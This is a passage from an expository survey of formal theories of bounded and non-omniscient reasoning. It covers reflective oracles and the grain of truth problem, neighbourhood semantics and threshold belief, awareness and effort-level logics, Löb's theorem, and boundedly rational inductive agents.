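No program can compute a reflective oracle, for much the same reason that none can compute a coherent assignment for PA. If a program could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to within 1/3, another program could use this to calculate the oracle's answer about its own output and then do the opposite. This second program never tosses a coin or consults the oracle, so the oracle's answer about it must be certain, but the program always makes that answer wrong. A program that consults the oracle can't do this, because it gets only one random answer and not the probability of each answer.

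Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their algorithm builds tables that, at level k, give the probability of a yes for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. At level 3, each of three questions has nine possible values, so there are 729 tables. The algorithm tests a table by running the programs in those questions for k steps each and checking whether the results so far conflict with the table. If a table passes, the algorithm looks for a more precise one at the next level. If none passes there, it goes back and tries another.

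A reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test, so the search never runs out of tables. Each level has finitely many tables (already about 10^30 at level 10), so the program eventually stops changing its choice at any given level.

Leike and colleagues call their results "purely theoretical", but think limit-computability suggests that practical methods could follow. Limit-computability is weak evidence for that, because no program can bound the remaining error in general, as is also true of coherent assignments.

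### The grain of truth problem

So far, the agents have known each other's programs, but players usually have to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever. They proved that if each player acts optimally given her beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, the players eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium. They called the condition on beliefs a *grain of truth*.

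The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on her beliefs about the others. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) attributes the difficulty to infinite regresses that arise when agents model other agents who are modelling them.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small class of strategies contains a best response to any probabilities a player gives to the strategies in it. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The class consists of the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, and defect from then on", one for each t, along with the version that sets no final round. If we add tit for tat, which copies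 the opponent's last move, a player's best response may no longer be in the class.

Adding the missing response does not necessarily help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the addition changes the other player's beliefs, and his new best response may also be missing. The class of all computable strategies fails too, because a player generally needs more computing power than her opponents to respond optimally to all of them.

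Leike and colleagues solve the problem with the class of all strategies that programs can carry out using one shared reflective oracle. Some of these programs might never choose a move, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every program counts as a strategy. A player can spread her beliefs over the whole class while her own program still belongs to it. To update those beliefs, she needs the probability they gave to the game's history so far, which her program gets by querying the oracle about itself. The program then queries the oracle again to find her best move.

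Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that it did not give a fully correct formulation or proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem. They supply the missing construction and proof, and show that players need not know that their opponents are Bayesians.

In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time, though they needn't do so at first. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who has noticed that her opponent usually plays rock should play paper, and Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for her to play a Nash equilibrium before she has learned more.

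### Two impossibility results

Earlier theorems seemed to rule out any large class with a grain of truth. John Nachbar proved that four reasonable conditions on a class of strategies cannot all hold at once. One condition is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one plays with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class breaks this condition. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the move the tth program is more likely to make, then plays the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the class is the tth program for some t, so in round t this strategy never makes the same move.

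Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different obstacle. Suppose we add a tiny random amount to each payoff in Matching Pennies. Each player's two options will then almost never have exactly the same expected value, so rational players will not randomise. They must then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit a correct prediction.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can restore a tie by changing the probabilities it assigns to programs that never halt, because those probabilities affect what the players believe. This answers the theorem, but it means the players randomise partly because of invented behaviour for programs that would never have made a move. That makes the result less convincing as an explanation of why real players randomise.

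### When the players don't know the game

The convergence result also depends on the players knowing which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show how it can fail when they don't. In repeated Matching Pennies, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, but she could win them all by always playing heads, and the second could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads.

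Neither player changes strategy if both start out almost certain that deviating will bring a payoff of zero forever. These beliefs give some probability to the truth, but the players never make the move that would prove them wrong. So a grain of truth is not enough here, even for players who are perfectly rational given their beliefs.

The remedy is Thompson sampling. A player picks one hypothesis about her environment at random, according to its current probability, and acts as if it were true for some time before picking again. Eventually she tries the moves she would otherwise have avoided. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, the chance that each is playing a nearly optimal response approaches 1. The result covers only situations that come up, since players cannot learn about the ones they never reach.

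*Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* describes this work as the most serious attack on the problem to date, but objects that Thompson sampling sacrifices many periods of play before it converges. This matters most in the cases that motivate the remedy, because if a move really does bring a payoff of zero forever, a player who tries it to learn its effects never recovers.

### One oracle for everyone

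All these results require the players to consult the same oracle. If one driver's oracle selects "both keep left" and the other's selects "both keep right", each driver gets a definite but wrong prediction about the other, and they crash. Choosing a program that approaches an oracle in the limit doesn't solve this, because the drivers would also have to agree on the program.

Wyeth and colleagues share this doubt about human players. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one way to model where it stops. But they write that "it is hard to see how" the assumption of a common oracle could be justified. They find the assumption more plausible for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest it could apply to members of a common culture or the parts of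 a single mind. A common culture might explain why both drivers keep left, but that agreement is much weaker than sharing an answer to every question about every program.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues apply the idea to agents that predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world. This changes what the agents do, because an agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about a similar agent.

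Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues hold the opponent's move fixed when they compare actions, so they always defect and get $1 each. An embedded agent might instead believe there is a 0.9 probability that its copy will choose the same action it does. It then expects 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 from cooperating and 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.40 from defecting, so it cooperates. The Nash equilibrium result therefore depends on causal decision theory as well as on the oracle.

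An agent can reason like this without being told that it has a copy. Meulemans and colleagues give simpler worlds a higher initial probability, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle also solves the grain of truth problem for embedded agents, but they object to how the oracle treats programs that never halt. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two programs that might produce the next observation, which is either 0 or 1. One outputs 1 with probability 0.8, and the other runs forever. If the oracle treats the second program as if it output 1, the agent's prediction for 1 is 0.9. If the oracle treats it as if it output 0, the prediction is 0.4. Nothing about the second program justifies either number. They add that the agent's predictions still converge on the truth if the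 world keeps producing observations, so the arbitrary choices mainly affect what the agent believes early on.

Their alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, is a single predictor that averages over all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult an oracle that answers only questions about the predictor's own probabilities. A program that never halts adds nothing to the probability of 1 or 0, so in the example the predictor gives 0.4 to 1, 0.1 to 0 and the remaining 0.5 to no further output.

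This removes the arbitrary choices but adds restrictions. Agents that use the inductor must all start with the same prior probabilities, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle can have different ones. A program must also fix its maximum number of questions before it asks any, so an agent cannot plan perfectly over an unlimited future and can only look a certain number of steps ahead, with some error. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents keep looking further ahead and their errors shrink to zero, each eventually plays a nearly optimal response to its own beliefs. With a fixed number of steps, this can fail even when the beliefs contain a grain of truth.

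The limit applies to questions, not computing time, so these agents are no more like people who have to stop thinking and act. It is also unknown whether a prior determines a unique reflective universal inductor. If it doesn't, agents with the same prior would still have to agree on which inductor to use.

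## Belief operators built on neighbourhoods

Hintikka's logic of belief uses a single set of possible worlds for everything a person believes, so it automatically combines her beliefs. Neighbourhood semantics, which Richard Montague and Dana Scott proposed around 1970, uses a separate set of worlds for each belief, so she can hold two beliefs without combining them.

### A set of worlds for each belief

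Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race. There are three worlds, one for each winner. "Horse 1 or horse 2 wins" is true at worlds 1 and 2, so it corresponds to the set {1, 2}. A neighbourhood model gives each world a list of such sets, called neighbourhoods. A person believes a sentence at a world if the set of worlds where the sentence is true is on that world's list.

If the list can contain any sets, very few rules of belief hold. Someone whose list contains only {1, 2} believes that horse 1 or horse 2 wins, but not that some horse wins. Each of the usual rules requires the list to meet a particular condition.

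| If the list includes | then she believes |
|---|---|
| every larger set that contains a set on the list | whatever follows from any one of her beliefs |
| the overlap of any two sets on the list | "A and C" whenever she believes A and believes C |
| the set of all worlds | every theorem |

The first condition works because if A entails C, the worlds where C is true include all the worlds where A is true. The second works because "A and C" is true exactly where the two sets overlap, and the third because a theorem is true at every world.

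Together, the three conditions make the belief operator normal. If she believes A and "if A then C", the overlap of the two sets is on her list, and C is true throughout that overlap, so she believes C. When there are finitely many worlds, the overlap of all her sets is on the list, and she believes exactly what is true throughout it. Guallart (2024) calls such a list "augmented" in *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty*. An augmented list gives the same beliefs as Hintikka's single set of worlds.

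Without the second condition, the list can describe a reasoner who proved A on Monday and "if A then B" on Tuesday but never combined them, because it can contain the sets for both statements without containing their intersection.

### Threshold belief and the lottery

Probabilities are a natural way to fill in the list of believed propositions. Under *threshold belief*, a person believes every proposition whose probability is at or above a fixed number. One example is a lottery with 20 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and a threshold of 0.9.

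| Sentence | Probability | Believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Some ticket wins | 1 | yes |
| Ticket 1 loses | 0.95 | yes |
| Tickets 1 and 2 both lose | 0.90 | yes |
| Tickets 1, 2 and 3 all lose | 0.85 | no |
| All 20 tickets lose | 0 | no |

She believes of each ticket that it will lose, and she also believes that one of them will win. If her beliefs were closed under conjunction, she would have to believe that all 20 tickets lose, which she knows to be false. With a higher threshold, the same problem arises in a bigger lottery. For a threshold of 0.999, 1,000 tickets are enough.

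Modus ponens fails for the same reason. She believes that tickets 1 and 2 both lose. She also believes "if tickets 1 and 2 both lose, then tickets 1, 2 and 3 all lose", which has a probability of 0.95 because it is false only if ticket 3 wins. But the conclusion has a probability of only 0.85, so she does not believe it.

Philosophers have called this the lottery paradox since Henry Kyburg discussed it in 1961. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, see nothing paradoxical in giving a conjunction a lower probability than its parts. In their version, believing A means giving it a probability strictly above the threshold, which makes certain bets on A worth taking. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent who believes A should be willing to pay $9 for a bet that pays $10 if A is true.

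The lottery supports their view. If she makes this bet on each of the 20 sentences "this ticket loses", she pays $180. She wins exactly 19 of the bets, so she gets $190 back and makes a sure profit of $10. If she follows the conjunction rule and makes the same bet on the conjunction, she is sure to lose $9.

### Axioms for belief as willingness to bet

Van Eijck and Renne's basic logic, KB, has one operator for certainty (probability 1) and another for belief. Its axioms amount to the following:

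- She is certain of every theorem, and her certainties are closed under modus ponens. Whatever she is certain of is true, and she is certain about what she is and isn't certain of.
- She does not believe a contradiction.
- If she believes A, she is certain that she believes it. If she doesn't believe A, she is certain that she doesn't.
- If she is certain of "if A then C" and believes A, she believes C.

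The last axiom is a weakened form of modus ponens. A person can combine one uncertain belief with any number of certainties, but not always with another uncertain belief.

These axioms hold at every threshold, but they also allow patterns of belief that no probabilities could produce. Van Eijck and Renne adapt an example from Peter Walley and Terrence Fine, which can be told as a race between seven horses, *a* to *g*. For each of the trios *efg*, *abg*, *adf*, *bde*, *ace*, *cdg* and *bcf*, someone believes that the winner is in the trio but does not believe that it is among the other four horses (*abcd* in the case of *efg*). These beliefs are consistent with KB. Whatever the threshold, they require every trio to be more probable than every foursome. But each horse is in three of the trios and four of the foursomes, so the trios' probabilities add up to 3 and the foursomes' to 4, which makes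 the average trio less probable than the average foursome.

For a threshold of one half, three more principles exclude all such patterns:

1. She never believes both A and not-A.
2. If she does not believe not-A, and C would add at least one possibility to A, then she believes "A or C". This is because A has a probability of at least one half, and the extra possibility takes it above that.
3. Take two lists with the same number of sentences, and suppose she is certain that at least as many sentences are true on the second list as on the first. If she believes the first sentence on the first list and does not believe the negation of any of the others on it, then she believes at least one sentence on the second list.

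The third principle comes from a theorem of Dana Scott. The sentences on the first list have an average probability above one half, so those on the second list do too, and at least one of the sentences on the second list must have a probability above one half. If the trios form the first list and the foursomes the second, there has to be at least one foursome that she believes contains the winner.

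Van Eijck and Renne credit Wolfgang Lenzen with proving in 1980 that principles of this kind are complete for a threshold of one half, meaning that every law of belief at that threshold follows from them. They left the problem open for all other thresholds, including the 0.9 threshold used for the lottery.

### Beliefs under a supposition

A list of believed sets also doesn't determine what someone should believe after she learns something. In *Conditional Belief, Knowledge and Probability*, Van Eijck and Li (2017) imagine that Alice has one of 10,000 lottery tickets and irrationally believes it will win. Her list consists of every set that includes the world where her ticket wins. She then learns that a different ticket has won. The obvious update is to delete every world where that ticket didn't win from each of her sets. This empties the set that contained only the world where her own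 ticket wins, so Alice now believes a contradiction.

Van Eijck and Li instead give her a separate list for each supposition. She believes A on the supposition that Q if, given Q, she considers A more likely than not. When she learns that Q is true, she adopts the list she already had for Q. The new language can also compare probabilities. A is more probable than C if she believes A on the supposition that exactly one of them is true.

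Their basic axioms allow the lists for different suppositions to conflict. For example, an urn contains 30 red balls, 30 green balls, and 60 that are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. Alice dislikes unknown odds, so she believes the next ball is red on the supposition that it is red or yellow, and green on the supposition that it is green or blue. One of these suppositions must be true, and on either one she believes that the ball is red or green. But without a supposition she doesn't believe this, because exactly half the balls are red or green.

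No probabilities fit these beliefs, because if red is more probable than yellow and green is more probable than blue, then "red or green" is more probable than "yellow or blue". Alice violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which here means that she should believe A if she believes it both when supposing Q and when supposing not-Q. Van Eijck and Li show that adding one more family of axioms, closely related to Scott's principle, makes the logic complete for probabilities.

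### Equivalent sentences

Threshold belief can't represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi. It starts from coherent probabilities, which assign 0 or 1 to D, the sentence that the digit is a 7. If D is a theorem, she believes it at every threshold. Threshold belief allows her to believe each of several premises without believing their conjunction, because uncertainty builds up across premises. But a proof from axioms she is certain of adds no uncertainty, however long it is.

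Guallart uses neighbourhoods to model *belief functions*, a looser kind of probability that can leave part of a person's confidence uncommitted. Ann might think the probability of rain is at least 0.5 without having an exact figure in mind. Her belief function could give 0.5 to rain and 0.2 to no rain, and leave the other 0.3 open. Belief functions represent incomplete evidence well, but they have the same problem, because they still give 1 to the set of all worlds and therefore to every theorem.

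The problem remains even if we drop all the conditions on the list, because the list contains sets of worlds rather than sentences. If two sentences are true at the same worlds, they correspond to the same set, and she believes both or neither. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s. If the axioms of set theory are true at every world, then so are Fermat's last theorem and 2+2=4. On this account, anyone who believed that 2+2=4 in 1900 also believed Fermat's last theorem. We could remove the set of all worlds from her list, but then she wouldn't believe that 2+2=4 either.

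If we keep the condition on larger sets, every non-empty list includes the set of all worlds, because that set contains every other set. Anyone who believes anything then believes every theorem.

### Awareness and algorithms

To separate equivalent sentences, a model has to refer to the sentences themselves. In the awareness approach, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1988, a person knows A if A is true at every world she considers possible and she is aware of A. A separate list of the sentences she is aware of can include 2+2=4 and leave out Fermat's last theorem.

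Halpern and Pucella find this most natural when someone lacks a concept. Economists, for example, often assume that people are aware of exactly the sentences whose basic terms are familiar to them. But this does not explain mathematical ignorance. Fermat's last theorem uses only addition, powers and whole numbers, so anyone familiar with those would count as aware of it and would therefore know it. To describe a real mathematician, the list would have to include or exclude sentences one by one.

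In the algorithmic approach, a person knows A if her algorithm outputs "yes" when given A, rather than "no" or "don't know". Halpern and Pucella use this approach to describe an eavesdropper who intercepts encrypted messages. His algorithm can split a message into its parts and decrypt anything for which he has the key, but it can't break a cipher. Suppose he intercepts a message encrypted with one key, along with a copy of that key encrypted with a second. His algorithm can find the contents of the message only if he has the second key, which lets him recover the first.

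This approach is useful when we know how someone reasons. If we don't know how an eavesdropper reasons and only care whether he has read the message, Halpern and Pucella recommend using awareness instead.

### Belief at a given level of effort

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, keep neighbourhoods but replace the worlds with partial descriptions, which might make p true and leave q undecided. They use Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, in which a sentence can be true, false or undecided. "p or q" is true if either part is true, and undecided if both parts are undecided, so a description that leaves p undecided also leaves "p or not-p" undecided. No sentence is true under every description, so this logic has no tautologies, and believing one classical tautology doesn't commit a person to believing the rest.

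If someone learns "p or q", her list gains a set of two descriptions, one that makes p true and one that makes q true. At effort level 0, she believes whatever is true under every description in one of her sets, and she can combine her beliefs in simple ways, such as by conjunction. When one of her sets contains a single description, she can also remove the descriptions that conflict with it from her other sets. If she learns p and "if p then r", she removes the description on which p is false, which leaves only the one on which r is true, so she believes r at effort level 0.

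At level 1, she can also reason by cases, supposing first that some basic sentence is true and then that it is false. At level k, she can nest such suppositions k deep. Even modus ponens sometimes requires reasoning by cases. Suppose she learns "p or q" and "if p or q, then r". Neither set contains only one description, so she can't eliminate anything and does not believe r at level 0. At level 1, supposing that p is true gives her r, and supposing that p is false gives her q and then r. Since r holds in both cases, she believes it.

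Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which Pettigrew's student checked with a truth table, also takes one level of effort, because she can verify it without considering whether q is true. If p is true, the whole sentence is true because its consequent is p. If p is false, "p → q" is true, so "(p → q) → p" is false and the whole sentence is true.

The levels have three attractive properties:

- Everything she believes at one level, she also believes at every higher level.
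- If she has learned only finitely many sentences, everything that follows from them appears at some level, and nothing else does.
- For any fixed level, a program can work out in polynomial time whether she believes a given sentence, provided that the sentences she has learned are in a simple standard form.

The theory therefore describes a reasoner who is competent at every level and omniscient only in the limit.

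However, the logic covers only propositional sentences, so it can't express the structure of a sentence like D or of its proof. It also measures effort only by the depth of the suppositions, and Klassen and colleagues say that someone still needs to compare it with how people perform. An agent with contradictory beliefs will believe every sentence once she makes enough effort.

The logic also leaves out beliefs about beliefs, although reasoning effort often matters for these. Klassen and colleagues give the example of an instructor who truthfully tells her students that an exam will be easy. Her statement is useful to them because it is about how hard the answers are to find. People can also tell when effort would be pointless. John McCarthy pointed out that you can be sure you won't work out by reasoning alone whether the president is standing.

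### Expressive power and probability

Halpern and Pucella credit the logician Heinrich Wansing, and Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, with showing that awareness, algorithms, lists of known sentences and impossible worlds can all represent the same states of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella add that this equivalence depends on an odd case, in which the person considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then true at all the worlds she considers possible, because there aren't any, so the awareness list alone determines what she knows.

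If an agent has to consider at least one consistent world possible, she can no longer know both A and not-A in either an awareness model or a model with impossible worlds. But in an awareness model she can still know that she knows A without knowing A, because she can be aware of the sentence "I know A" but not of A itself. This can't happen in a model with impossible worlds if she considers at least one consistent world possible.

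The four approaches differ more when the model includes probabilities. Awareness determines which sentences a person knows but doesn't affect her probabilities, so equivalent sentences still have the same probability and P(D) is still 0 or 1. Algorithms and lists of known sentences don't help either, because they determine what she knows without using the worlds that carry the probabilities. Only impossible worlds allow her to give D a probability of 1/10, because their only general restriction on the probability of a single sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1.

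Halpern and Pucella reach a similar conclusion about a person who doesn't know whether a large number is prime. If it is prime, an awareness model can use a single world where it is prime and leave the sentence "the number is prime" off her list. This describes her doubt poorly, because in the model she doesn't know that the number is prime but also doesn't consider it possible that it isn't.

All these approaches describe limited belief without determining which beliefs a limited person should have. As Halpern and Pucella point out, whoever builds the model has to explain where the list or the algorithm comes from. Someone who is aware of A but never considers "A or C" makes no mistake under the awareness approach. Effort levels are better here because they follow from a definite method of reasoning. But Klassen and colleagues leave the choice of how much effort a question deserves to a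 separate mechanism, and no rule prevents someone from stopping at level 0.

### Löb's theorem

Closure under modus ponens and belief in every theorem also cause trouble for a reasoner who thinks about her own beliefs. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem about provability that also applies to belief. Suppose the reasoner has a normal belief operator, can express self-referential sentences, and has *positive introspection*, which means that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. By Löb's theorem, she believes "if I believe A, then A is true" only if she already believes A, so she can't trust her judgement about A in advance.

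To prove this, let S be the sentence "if I believe S, then A", and write BA for "she believes A".

| Step | Statement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S is equivalent to "if BS, then A" | self-reference |
| 2 | B(if S, then "if BS, then A") | belief in theorems |
| 3 | If BS, then B(if BS, then A) | modus ponens closure |
| 4 | If BS and BBS, then BA | modus ponens closure |
| 5 | If BS, then BBS | positive introspection |
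| 6 | If BS, then BA | steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | B(if BS, then BA) | belief in theorems |
| 8 | B(if BA, then A) | the assumption |
| 9 | B(if BS, then A) | both, from steps 7 and 8 |
| 10 | BS | both, from steps 1 and 9 |
| 11 | BA | steps 6 and 10 |

In steps 9 and 10, "both" means belief in theorems and modus ponens closure.

Now let A be "0=1". Most logics of belief include an axiom that she never believes a contradiction, so they prove "if I believe that 0=1, then 0=1". She believes every theorem, including this one, so by Löb's theorem she believes that 0=1. This contradicts the axiom, so the logic is inconsistent. Ahrenbach (2024) shows in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief all fail in this way once they allow self-reference. Logics of knowledge usually also have the axiom "if she knows A, then A is true", so by the same argument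 she knows every sentence.

PA avoids the contradiction because it can't prove its own consistency, and its version of Löb's theorem can be useful. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof in PA that the other will. PA can prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate", so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. If the programs have enough time to search, they find the proof and cooperate.

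Van Eijck and Renne's logic would also be inconsistent if its language allowed sentences like S. Threshold belief seems to avoid Löb's theorem because step 4 combines two beliefs, and their conclusion may fall below the threshold. But step 4 still works in this logic, because the reasoner is certain which things she believes and the axioms let her combine a certainty with a belief. Every other step that uses modus ponens has at least one theorem as a premise.

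Making her less certain about her own beliefs wouldn't be enough either. Let T be the sentence "I do not believe T", and take any threshold for belief above one half. The argument about L in Cieśliński and colleagues' system still works with belief in place of certainty. If she believed T, then by positive introspection she would also believe "I believe T", which contradicts T, and two contradictory sentences can't both have a probability above one half. So she does not believe T. This proves T, and since she believes every theorem, she believes T, which is a contradiction. The only closure property the argument needs is closure under single-premise entailment, which every threshold operator has.

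Ahrenbach instead keeps closure under modus ponens and belief in theorems, but drops positive introspection, which removes step 5. He also drops the principle that an agent who lacks a belief believes that she lacks it, because in his system it would bring positive introspection back. He replaces it with the weaker requirement that an agent who believes A does not believe that she fails to know A. He considers this more realistic for people, who aren't always aware of what they know.

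Dropping positive introspection removes the contradiction that T creates for a normal and consistent belief operator. Suppose there are two worlds, and at each the agent considers only the other possible. T can then be true at one world and false at the other. But at both worlds she is wrong about T and about whether she believes it.

Ahrenbach's logic does not make the agent less omniscient, because she still believes every theorem, including whichever of D and not-D is true. It also does not avoid all the paradoxes. Let U be the sentence "I do not know U". If she knew U, it would be true, and then she would not know it. So she does not know U. This proves U, and in Ahrenbach's logic she knows every theorem, so she knows U. The contradiction does not depend on introspection, and Ahrenbach can't avoid it by banning sentences like U, since he argues that a logic for human-like reasoners has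 to allow them.

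## The same three problems put to each proposal

The proposals start from different assumptions, so it helps to apply them to the same examples.

- *A theorem out of reach.* Let T be the sentence "the googolth binary digit of pi is 1", and suppose it is true. PA then proves T, but no physical machine could find the proof by any known method.
- *A sentence about one's own credence.* Let V be the sentence "my probability for V is below 0.5". For yes-or-no belief, the counterpart is "I do not believe this sentence".
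- *A choice.* An agent can take 60 cents or a bet that pays $1 if T is true. In a harder version, the payoff depends on what someone predicts the agent will do.

Most of the proposals are about belief, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choice. It describes an agent, called a *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA), that learns which advice leads to reward.

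The proposals also keep different parts of logical omniscience, and some satisfy more of its closure rules in the limit than at any finite stage.

| Proposal | Theorem T | Sentence V | The choice | Rules at a finite time | Rules in the limit | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed coherence (Pettigrew) | any probability until she rules out not-T | no account | whichever looks better to her; calculate first if worth the effort | those that follow from what she has noticed | full coherence, once she has ruled out every impossible world | computable for finitely many sentences |
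| Logical induction | any price today, 1 in the limit | approaches 0.5 over a series of such sentences | no rule | none guaranteed on a given day | full coherence | daily prices computable, limit limit-computable |
| Christiano's reflective assignment | 1 | exactly 0.5 | the bet on T | full coherence | the same | a limit-computable version exists |
| Reflective oracles | certainty after one question | 0.5, through random answers | the bet on T; Nash equilibrium against similar agents | full coherence available | the same | some limit-computable, none computable |
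| Threshold belief over PA | believed | contradiction, given positive introspection | the bet on T | every theorem, and whatever follows from a single belief | the same | some limit-computable, none computable |
| Effort levels (Klassen and colleagues) | not expressible | not expressible | no rule | conjunction, and reasoning by cases to a fixed depth | every propositional consequence | computable |
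| BRIA | no probability | learns to handle a similar offer | 60 cents, after enough similar choices | none | none proved | computable |

### The unproved theorem

Christiano's assignment, reflective oracles and threshold belief all accept T immediately. They leave out limits on computing because they are used to study self-reference, mutual prediction, and the way doubt builds up across premises, so they don't conflict with logical induction. Someone could consistently use a reflective oracle to analyse a game and a logical inductor to reason about pi.

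Relaxed coherence and logical induction disagree, but not about T on its own. Both allow someone to give T a probability of 0.9 for no particular reason.

Suppose that she considers a new remote digit every day and always gives 0.9 to its being a 1. If no fast program can predict the digits, about half of these sentences are false. A trader who sells her a $1 bet on each digit for 90 cents gains about 40 cents per bet on average, so she violates the logical induction criterion. But if she regards the digits as unrelated, her past mistakes give her no reason to change her mind, and Pettigrew's rules let her continue forever. Logical induction therefore provides a standard that relaxed coherence lacks, but that standard applies only to an endless series of answers.

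### The sentence about one's own credence

Logical induction, Christiano's assignment and reflective oracles all arrive at 0.5 for V or its counterpart, but they differ in what remains unknown. With a logical inductor, anyone who later computes the price exactly can tell whether the sentence was true. Under Christiano's assignment, V is false because its probability is exactly 0.5, but the reasoner can never learn this. A reflective oracle answers at random, so there is no hidden fact to discover.

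Threshold belief has no intermediate value to offer, so it has to give up positive introspection or the sentence itself.

### Learning to choose

Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the googolth digit and take the bet if it is a 1, but nobody can do this calculation. If no feasible method predicts such digits better than chance, the bet seems to be worth about 50 cents, and the agent should take the 60 cents instead. Oesterheld and colleagues justify this answer for an agent that faces a long series of similar choices.

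In each round, the agent chooses from a finite list of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for it. A BRIA must meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent gathers this evidence by sometimes taking the option that the hypothesis recommends. Each such test adds the reward minus the promise to the hypothesis's record, and over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

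The hypotheses are usually all the programs that run within some limit on computing time.

Suppose the agent chooses between two options in each round t. One pays $1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of pi is 1, and the other pays a sure amount that alternates between 40 and 60 cents. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After some point, the agent's estimate in each round is therefore at least that round's sure amount.

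Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 49 cents. It earns about 50 cents per test if the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits. Its record then rises by about a cent per test, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 49 cents in every round. The same argument works for any promise below 50 cents. If a hypothesis promises 90 cents for the digit, its record falls by about 40 cents per test, so the agent may reject it but must still test it occasionally.

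In the long run, the agent's estimates are therefore at least 50 cents when the sure amount is 40 cents and at least 60 when it is 60, so they average at least 55 cents. By the first condition, the agent must earn that much on average. Because it can't predict the digits, it has to bet on them when the sure amount is 40 cents and take the sure amount when it is 60, in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

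The general theorem covers any option with payoffs that look random to the agent. A fast program must be able to calculate each payoff's mean. No rule that runs within the agent's own time limit may select infinitely many rounds in which the payoffs average more or less than their means. The agent then earns at least the average of the means in the long run. (The definition as printed uses the sum of the differences, but the proof uses their average.)

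The promises are essential because an agent that compares only average rewards can prefer the worse hypothesis. Suppose that rounds alternate between a choice of 20 or 40 cents and a choice of 60 or 90. One hypothesis always takes the larger amount. Another does so in the poorer rounds but takes 60 cents in the richer ones. If the agent tests the better hypothesis only in poorer rounds and the worse one only in richer rounds, their average rewards are 40 and 60 cents. With promises, the better hypothesis can promise 40 cents in one round and 90 in the next, and the agent can't keep rejecting it because it always keeps its promises.

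A program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its savings if they are smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) dollars for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so it can always save up for another test. But the allowances in round n total less than 1.65/n dollars, so after a million rounds the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about $24 in total.

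The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could run the agent's program within its own time limit, it could promise $1 in every round and recommend an option that the agent does not take. The agent would never test the hypothesis and so could never get evidence against it.

As with logical induction, the guarantees may take effect only after a very long time. Suppose the sure amount is always 40 cents, the hypothesis recommending it is first on the list, and no hypothesis before the hundredth recommends the digit. With the allowance above, the hundredth hypothesis needs more than 10^1,700 rounds to save enough to outbid the first. A different allowance would shorten the wait, but the criterion puts no limit on it. A BRIA also maximises only the current round's reward, so it has no reason to give up a dollar now for two dollars later.

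### Actions the agent will not take

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that a logical inductor cannot make decisions simply by taking the option with the highest expected reward. They credit Garrabrant with identifying the reason, which is that beliefs about what will happen do not determine what would happen if the agent acted differently.

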